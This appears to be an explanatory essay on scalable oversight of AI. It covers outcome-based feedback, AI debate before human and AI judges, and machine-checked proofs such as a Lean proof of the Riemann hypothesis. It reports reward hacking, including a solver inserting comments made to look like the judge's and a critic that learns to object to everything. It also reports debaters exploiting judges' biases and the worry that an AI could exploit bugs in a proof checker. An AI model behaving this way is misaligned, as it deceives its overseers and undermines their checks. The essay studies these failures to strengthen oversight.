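Software often comes fairly close to meeting this condition. A program that passes a reviewer's three or four tests may still crash when customers use it, and the developer can then trace the fault. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of the flawed rewards, the models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But a security flaw may do no visible harm until an attacker finds it, so training could still favour programs with such flaws.

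Waiting for outcomes can be slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating them. A shopper asks a chatbot for advice and buys something, another model simulates whether the product meets her needs, and then she rates the advice. The chatbot should gain less from promising a feature that the product lacks, because she learns that it's missing before she rates the advice. However, if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot might learn to give advice that works out well only in the simulation.

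To judge answers by their outcomes, non-experts also need the outcomes to depend strongly enough on the answers. A shopper can easily tell when a kettle is faulty, but a patient may recover despite bad medical advice or stay ill despite good advice. A hospital could compare thousands of cases, but only if it had recorded which advice came from the model.

Feedback must also arrive before the damage is done. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research does not meet this condition, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Smaller failures do give some warning, as when testers learned about cheating on coding tasks without a catastrophe. But lessons from weaker models help only if stronger ones fail in similar ways, and deciding whether they will is itself one of the judgements that are hard to supervise.

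Developers can create some feedback without waiting for events. In the invented example, experts could remove the incentive by re-examining a random 14% of approved answers, provided they recognised every error. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and on completed research whose results the model has not seen. Such audits stop working once no expert can recognise the errors. The judge then needs other help, such as an opposing AI that points out the errors, or answers that a computer can check step by step.

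## Two AI systems arguing before a human judge

A judge who can't find the errors in a model's answer might still recognise them if somebody pointed them out. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, an oversight method based on this idea. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, receive opposing answers to a question. Each argues for its own answer and criticises the other's over a fixed number of rounds. A human judge reads the exchange, asks questions in some versions, and decides which answer is right.

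Developers can also train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. In an example from the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge is 75% confident in answer A, so the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. Since each side gains what the other loses, both have a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. Debaters must support their factual claims with evidence the judge can inspect, such as a scientific paper or a program she can run.

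The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people normally use chatbots this way too. But in experiments the consultant must usually defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right 50% of the time. Recchia and colleagues cite work with AI judges in which stronger consultants won more agreement and therefore made the judges less accurate.

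### What an opponent adds

An opponent can supply the fact a misleading speaker leaves out. For example, someone else who knew Steve could have told Andy about the mother in New York. A student who would never think of the work gravity does on a falling ball can follow the point once somebody makes it.

Debate also removes some misleading cues. Two copies of one model are equally fluent, quick and polite, so their manner gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer. According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, arguers who each defend only their own side can still reach the truth together if they examine each other's cases. Debate lets the judge benefit from that examination without knowing the subject.

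But an opponent can attack right answers too. In the invented example of a judge whose approval trains a model, she approved 80% of right answers and 92% of answers with hidden errors. Suppose an opponent now persuades her to reject a fraction *d* of the hidden errors she would have approved, and a fraction *f* of the right answers. Right answers win more approval than hidden errors if

0.80 × (1 − *f*) > 0.92 × (1 − *d*).

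If the opponent never talks the judge out of a right answer, it needs to expose more than 13% of the hidden errors, as before. If it talks her out of one right answer in five, it needs to expose more than 30%.

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent attacks them. The 2018 proposal assumed that this is generally true. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worry that debaters have an incentive to persuade the judge even when this doesn't help her find the truth, and propose a more collaborative procedure. Debate also depends on the debaters really opposing each other. If both wanted the judge to believe the same falsehood, neither would expose it.

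### Early experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments with human judges used reading comprehension. Short debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) then found that longer debates between skilled human debaters led judges to the right answer more often than consultancy did. Many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that people also made fewer errors after debate than after consultancy when AI systems did the arguing, and that their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

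In both experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judges hadn't. The judges could understand the passages they were shown, so a debater could win by quoting the right paragraph. But a person judging a superhuman model might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

Debate has a smaller advantage on questions where no text is hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges and added questions in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but on questions without a hidden text it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

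### Judges who could not code

Researchers at New York University tried to create a gap in understanding by recruiting judges who knew nothing about programming. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes the experiment and why they abandoned it. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the right output with the help of one or two language models and a search engine.

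The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, with GPT-4 Turbo and fairly easy functions, the judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, with Claude 3 Opus and harder functions, the judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies.

These judges did well because the models lied badly. One consultant had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would find one in "Hello world", and it appealed to the function's "abstract logic". Other models contradicted themselves or conceded the point. Claude often refused to argue for a wrong answer, or switched sides. On harder questions, the models defending the right answer also made mistakes.

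The researchers did not count this as a negative result for debate, because an experiment on oversight needs a consultant who can fool people, and theirs seldom could. In principle, a good liar could have invented its own rules for the programming language and applied them consistently. Judges would then have needed to look up the real rules, but they searched less than twice per debate on average, and often for the wrong things. One reader suggested that judges should ask both debaters what to look up.

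The models in the conspiracy experiments argued for falsehoods much more competently, so this obstacle may have disappeared. But one judge in the second pilot remarked that they were inclined to believe a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the question was put. This is a little worrying, because a capable liar could easily do the same.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Each participant first chose the statement they thought was true. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed, which made the false statement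 more appealing. All participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again.

The study had 507 participants, spread over five experiments. The table shows how often they were right.

| Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
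| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement for single judges and both improvements from voting were statistically significant. The percentages for single judges correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

The improvement began from a low base, however. Guessing would have given 50%, and if the judges' poor start was partly bad luck, their accuracy would have moved back towards 50% on a second attempt even if they had learned nothing. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than that of people who had heard a consultant, but chance could easily produce a difference that large in groups of this size.

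Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Across the single judges and those who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% were right. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. A company that kept only these confident verdicts would discard most of its judges' verdicts, and a quarter of those it kept would be wrong.

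Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate could apply what they learned to a related question. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about a crash in 2000. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the question the debate was about. This suggests the benefit carries over, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

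Voting gave the best results. In the weighted version, the votes of judges who were more confident after the debate counted for more. Discussion did not clearly help. Groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes were correct 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. People who discussed the debate with two AI models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which may have been chance.

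### How large the gap was

Carro and colleagues recruited human judges without expertise in the subjects and used a strong model for the debaters, but they did not measure how much more the debaters knew than these judges. For AI judges, they relied on general benchmarks to show that the debater was more capable. They also did not have specialists check the statements.

The questions were hard because their subjects were obscure, but they required little reasoning. Anyone with an encyclopedia could check whether the aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. The experiment shows that debate can help people who don't know a fact, but not what happens when they can't follow the argument. In 2023, Michael and colleagues raised the possibility that on some questions the best strategy for both debaters would produce arguments too complex for the judge, leaving her with no way to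 choose.

AI judges benefited less reliably than people. Without instructions to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The stronger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, which would explain why they had little to gain and why several were much more accurate than the people.

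### Judges with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people tend to have firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, the judges could question the models, which were versions of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

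| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. It clearly outperformed consultancy only for people with mainstream views, mainly because they switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often (in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies).

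An opponent seems to have helped judges tell when to change their minds. Judges who began with moderate confidence changed 50% of their wrong answers and 20% of their right ones in debate, compared with 47% and 36% in consultancy. They were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one in debate, but only 1.3 times as likely in consultancy.

The judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which they talked to a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, counting "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

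This result is more encouraging than Carro's in one respect, because debate helped people whose beliefs might have led them to ignore the evidence. However, the debaters again had sources to cite, and many participants had probably heard similar arguments during the pandemic. Also, when people began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, debate corrected them only a third of the time.

### When nobody assigns the right answer

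In most of these experiments, one debater always defended the right answer. An AI company couldn't arrange this for a question it was unable to answer itself, so both debaters might be wrong.

Elasky and Nakasako let AI debaters choose their own positions on coding and reasoning problems. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the AI judges the answers without any arguments worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so.

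One response is to let the opponent criticise an answer without having to provide another. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and another decide whether to agree with it. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with a consultancy in which the proposer defended the answer it had actually reached, which is a fairer test than forcing it to defend a wrong one.

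The critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In those three, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

In these five pairings, debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge did less checking once a critic was present and treated the disagreement as one more opinion to report. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the need for the judge to check would make sense for people too. A critic helps by giving the judge something to check, and a judge who accepts a criticism because the critic sounds reliable is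 relying on the source again.

### Biases that several judges share

A criticism that the judge can check won't help if she bases her verdict on something else. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known solutions. When the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to common biases, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

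The researchers had selected debates in which the rewriting influenced at least one AI judge, so the effects might be smaller in ordinary debates. However, they had not trained the debaters to influence people, and such training might make the effects larger. Recognising the attempt may offer some protection. Participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but only 30% identified it. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. Asking judges to list the evidence first might help, although better judges may simply have paid more attention to it.

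Training could make such biases a bigger problem, because a debater that argues before the same judge thousands of times can learn which of the judge's weaknesses to exploit. Researchers call this *judge hacking*. Carro and colleagues cite a proposal by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) to replace the single judge with a jury, since an appeal that works on one person may fail on another.

How much a jury helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong

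(3 × 0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of the time. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind changes nothing.

Carro and colleagues' results with human judges fit this argument, since votes were more accurate than single judges. Their AI juries show the danger of having similar members. They gave some judges on each panel a true belief about the subject and others a false one. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Forcing panels of three copies to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

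These results favour independent votes from varied judges over a discussion that ends in consensus. They are preliminary because the mixed panels varied both the models and their assigned personalities, and the experiment included no debater trained to win over a jury. People from different backgrounds can also share a bias, which a jury would not correct.

### A debate that tolerates unknown errors

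If designers know that a certain kind of question misleads people, they can avoid asking it. Errors in unknown places are harder to deal with. In the 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute sets out a mathematical version of the problem. The judge is a function

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. People may answer the same question differently, so the function gives each question a distribution instead of one fixed answer. In the kind of debate Irving has in mind, debaters break a large question into smaller ones, and the judge answers only some of the smallest.

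Asking more people is a fairly easy way to handle random errors. If each person has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of 11 independent people is right about 92% of the time. But if a question misleads people so that each has only a 30% chance, the majority is right about 8% of the time. The debate then has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody needs to know which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution. If Alice still wins, her argument did not depend on any small group of answers being right. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim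 survives errors of this size.

Suppose Alice argues that a program is safe, and her argument depends entirely on a person's answer about one line of code. Bob can overrule that answer and win, even if the person was right. Alice would do better with several separate arguments that rest on different kinds of question. The protocol is therefore cautious and will reject some true claims that have only one good argument in their favour.

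A reader's comment on the post shows how severe this can be. If ε is 1% and fewer than 1% of the questions in the distribution concern cryptography, Bob could overrule every answer about cryptography. Alice could then never win an argument that needed one. (The reader makes the point with an example about whether computer programs ever stop running.)

Another difficulty is that people's error rate depends on which questions they are asked, and debaters choose their questions in order to win. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but that low rate would not protect the judge if debaters steered the debate so that 30% of her questions misled her. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume how often people answer those questions correctly.

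The rule is hard to put into practice because Bob can't list every question he would overrule. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it arises, resetting it every time so its answers stay consistent. Researchers could test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance.

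Nobody knows how to choose ε with confidence, because many of the important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. One suggestion in the comments is to have larger teams of experts spend longer on a sample of questions. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. This would find the most error the system can allow for while still making useful progress, but it wouldn't measure how many errors people actually make.

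### What training does to the debaters

Most debate experiments use models not trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on a reading task and found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Training consultants to persuade the judge had no such benefit.

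In August 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported a stronger test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems using *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which an AI judge takes the place of human raters. The judge was a weaker model without access to the correct answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a second copy of the model first criticised the solution, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

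Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well without doing the task well. For example, the solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver kept most of what it had learned. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

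Keeping its accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a company that doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but during training it learned to solve the problems correctly anyway. This was a milder test than training a model that had developed its own reasons to deceive.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it was rewarded more for objecting. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words largely fixed this, but may have prevented it from explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

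When the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly, even though it could learn to recognise wrong solutions. This casts doubt on the hope that an honest expert can always make a weaker judge see the flaw. The experiment used mathematics problems with definite answers, and the judge was an AI. People may have different weaknesses, and they can't read thousands of debates as quickly.

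### Success as the gap grows

Even if debate works with today's models, it may fail with much stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using AI systems on both sides of four oversight games, including debate. They compared ability using Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one it loses.

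Debate had the highest success rate of the four games when the gap in ability was the same. But Elasky and colleagues, summarising the work, report that success fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at persuading the judge, as expected when their opponents improved too.

Developers might keep each gap in ability small by using a chain of overseers, in which people supervise a slightly stronger system and that system supervises the next. The chain can fail at any link, so if five links each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all five work only 77% of the time. AI judges can improve along with the debaters, but a human judge at the start of the chain has to rely on arguments she can follow and evidence she can check.

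## Mathematical and cryptographic results that people need not take on trust

A judge doesn't need a debate when an AI's answer comes with evidence that settles the question. Sperber and colleagues remark that some claims are believable even from an untrustworthy source, such as a logical proof or a statement in French that the speaker can say a few words in French. Such claims are exceptions, because listeners can usually judge a claim only against their background beliefs, which may also be wrong.

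In 2026 AI systems produced several mathematical and cryptographic results on problems that had defeated human experts. Unusually, people could confirm these results without deciding whether the AI was honest or usually knew what it was talking about.

### Two numbers to multiply

RSA encryption works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product is very hard. Cryptographers measure how hard by trying to factor numbers from a published list of challenges. Weis (2026) used Claude to find the two factors of a 270-digit number from this list, and gives them in *RSA-896*. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means that about 1,100 graphics processors were running at once on average.

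Any computer can confirm the factors in well under a second by multiplying them. Each has 135 digits, so a person could do the same on paper with 18,225 single-digit multiplications. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as the challenge number does. Wrong factors could match those three digits by chance, but their product could not match all 270 digits of the challenge number.

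*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Weis works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. That would normally be a reason to discount what he says about Claude's abilities, but readers can check the factors themselves by multiplying them. They still have to take Weis's word for how much of the work Claude did and how long the search took.

### A proof of 17 million lines

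The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), so Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. A person who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish.

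With Lean, people don't have to read a proof to check it. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on what the proof is about or why anyone thought it would work.

Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

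The day after Alpöge's announcement, the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
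| Does the formal statement say what the hypothesis says? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

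The comparison matters because a file could define "zeta function" as something simpler and then prove an easy theorem that looks like a hard one. The community therefore wrote its own file, which contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Someone could also fake a proof by adding the conclusion, or something that implies it, as a new axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compiled all 175,187 files, rechecked each one with the kernel, and used a second, independently written kernel to check the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on. At MIT, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used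 was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

The remaining worry was a bug in the kernel itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and some people feared that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being told to. Still, the best protection is to use several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner had also just built con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false proof, and it accepted the Riemann proof too.

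Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Rubinstein published his scripts and Sutherland published the exported proof, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude. The people who compiled the code all got the same exported file. The use of Claude would be a serious objection if Rubinstein and Sutherland had asked it for its opinion of the proof, because one model would in effect have been reviewing its own work.

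Five days after the original release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that it proves the same theorems and that all six kernels he tried accepted it.

### What people still have to read

No checker can tell whether a formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People have to read it and decide. In ordinary notation, the version in Mathlib is:

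Every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless *s* = 1 or *s* = −2(*n* + 1) for some natural number *n*.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The condition on *n* excludes the long-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are not part of the hypothesis. The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function is undefined, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

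A tiny change, allowing *n* to be any complex number, would ruin the statement. Every *s* would then equal −2(*n* + 1) for some *n*, so the statement would exclude every zero and be vacuously true. Lean and every kernel would accept a three-line proof of it.

Mistakes in the other direction are less dangerous. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it and people would soon notice the mistake.

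The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is short and was in Mathlib before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could tailor it to what they were able to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it was added. Other statements are much harder to check. Stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

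So the words "checked in Lean" are themselves only a cue. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed the code proved the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time. Torres also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen find that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A valid Lean proof shows that the statement in its code is true, but the argument in the accompanying paper may still contain mistakes.

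People can also know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof for human readers. The guide is a working draft and still relies on thirteen assumptions it doesn't prove, so readers have to go back to the Lean code for those. A one-paragraph explanation of the main idea from Claude would be ordinary testimony, which could be wrong even though the proof is right.

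### When people still needed experts

On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). The 940-page proof was written entirely without AI and had no Lean version. Vakil told readers that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had studied it closely for months, and said he had "great faith in Brian's judgement".

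This is a source check, and a good one by human standards, since Conrad is an expert and had put in the work. Vakil was also careful to call the proof "proposed" and to ask others to check it. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The machine's proof was easier to accept, even though it was longer and nobody had reason to trust the machine without checking its proof.

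AI proofs without formal versions need expert readers too. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, and more than half had no Lean code. Buzzard reports that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Proof checkers catch this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss.

Much scientific work has no formal version. In 2026, the physicist Matthew Schwartz described finding errors in an AI collaborator's calculation. Kubsch cites him as an example of a scientist working with an AI whose output people must check. A physics calculation often depends on choices, such as which effects are small enough to ignore, and a kernel can't test those choices unless someone first expresses them mathematically.

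A wrong answer can pass quick tests. For example, a formula for the period of a pendulum should give a result in seconds, but it still will if it contains π where it needs 2π. Checking the formula against a known case would catch that mistake, but not one that matters only in the new case. Finding the remaining mistakes takes someone who understands the calculation well enough to redo the doubtful parts. A person without a physicist's training would have had to take the AI's word for much of it.

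### Which oversight questions work this way

In the successful cases, the AI supplied an object, such as a pair of factors or a proof file, and people checked it with a fixed procedure that a false claim would fail. Finding the object took far more work than checking it. Alpöge and Claude had worked for months, while con-leche checked the Riemann proof in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half hours on a single thread. Computer scientists study this gap between finding and checking as the question of whether P equals NP.

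The value of such a check doesn't depend on who is speaking. A judge can infer less from fluency when the speaker is a machine, but false factors never multiply to the right product. There is a tiny chance that a false Lean proof gets past every checker. That chance could grow if a very capable AI searched for bugs, so people have to keep improving the checkers.

A judge learns much less when an AI fails to supply a proof. The AI may be right about something it cannot prove, and a judge who accepted only proofs would have to ignore most of what the AI knows.

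In AI oversight, people can check some claims without trusting the model that makes them. An engineer can test a model's claim to have found a security flaw by running the attack on a test machine. A model can also supply a formal proof that a program never reads outside its allotted memory. As AI makes such proofs easier to produce, developers could demand them for far more software than they do now.

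People would still have to state the right requirement. A company might ask for a proof that a program always returns a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets that requirement. The company also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. For a complicated system, it may not think of every such condition.

Proving that a research plan is safe is much harder. Somebody would have to write down what counts as harm, how the new system will behave, and how people will respond to it. A proof could then show that no harm follows from those assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. The judge would have to decide that by how plausible they seem, on a subject that the AI may know better than she does.

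Parts of the plan may be easier to check. Engineers might prove that a program cannot open a network connection, provided their model of the computer is accurate. A critic who says the plan's monitoring software misses a certain kind of attack can supply an example for the judge to run. But even if no critic finds such an example, the plan may still contain errors that its reviewers cannot see.
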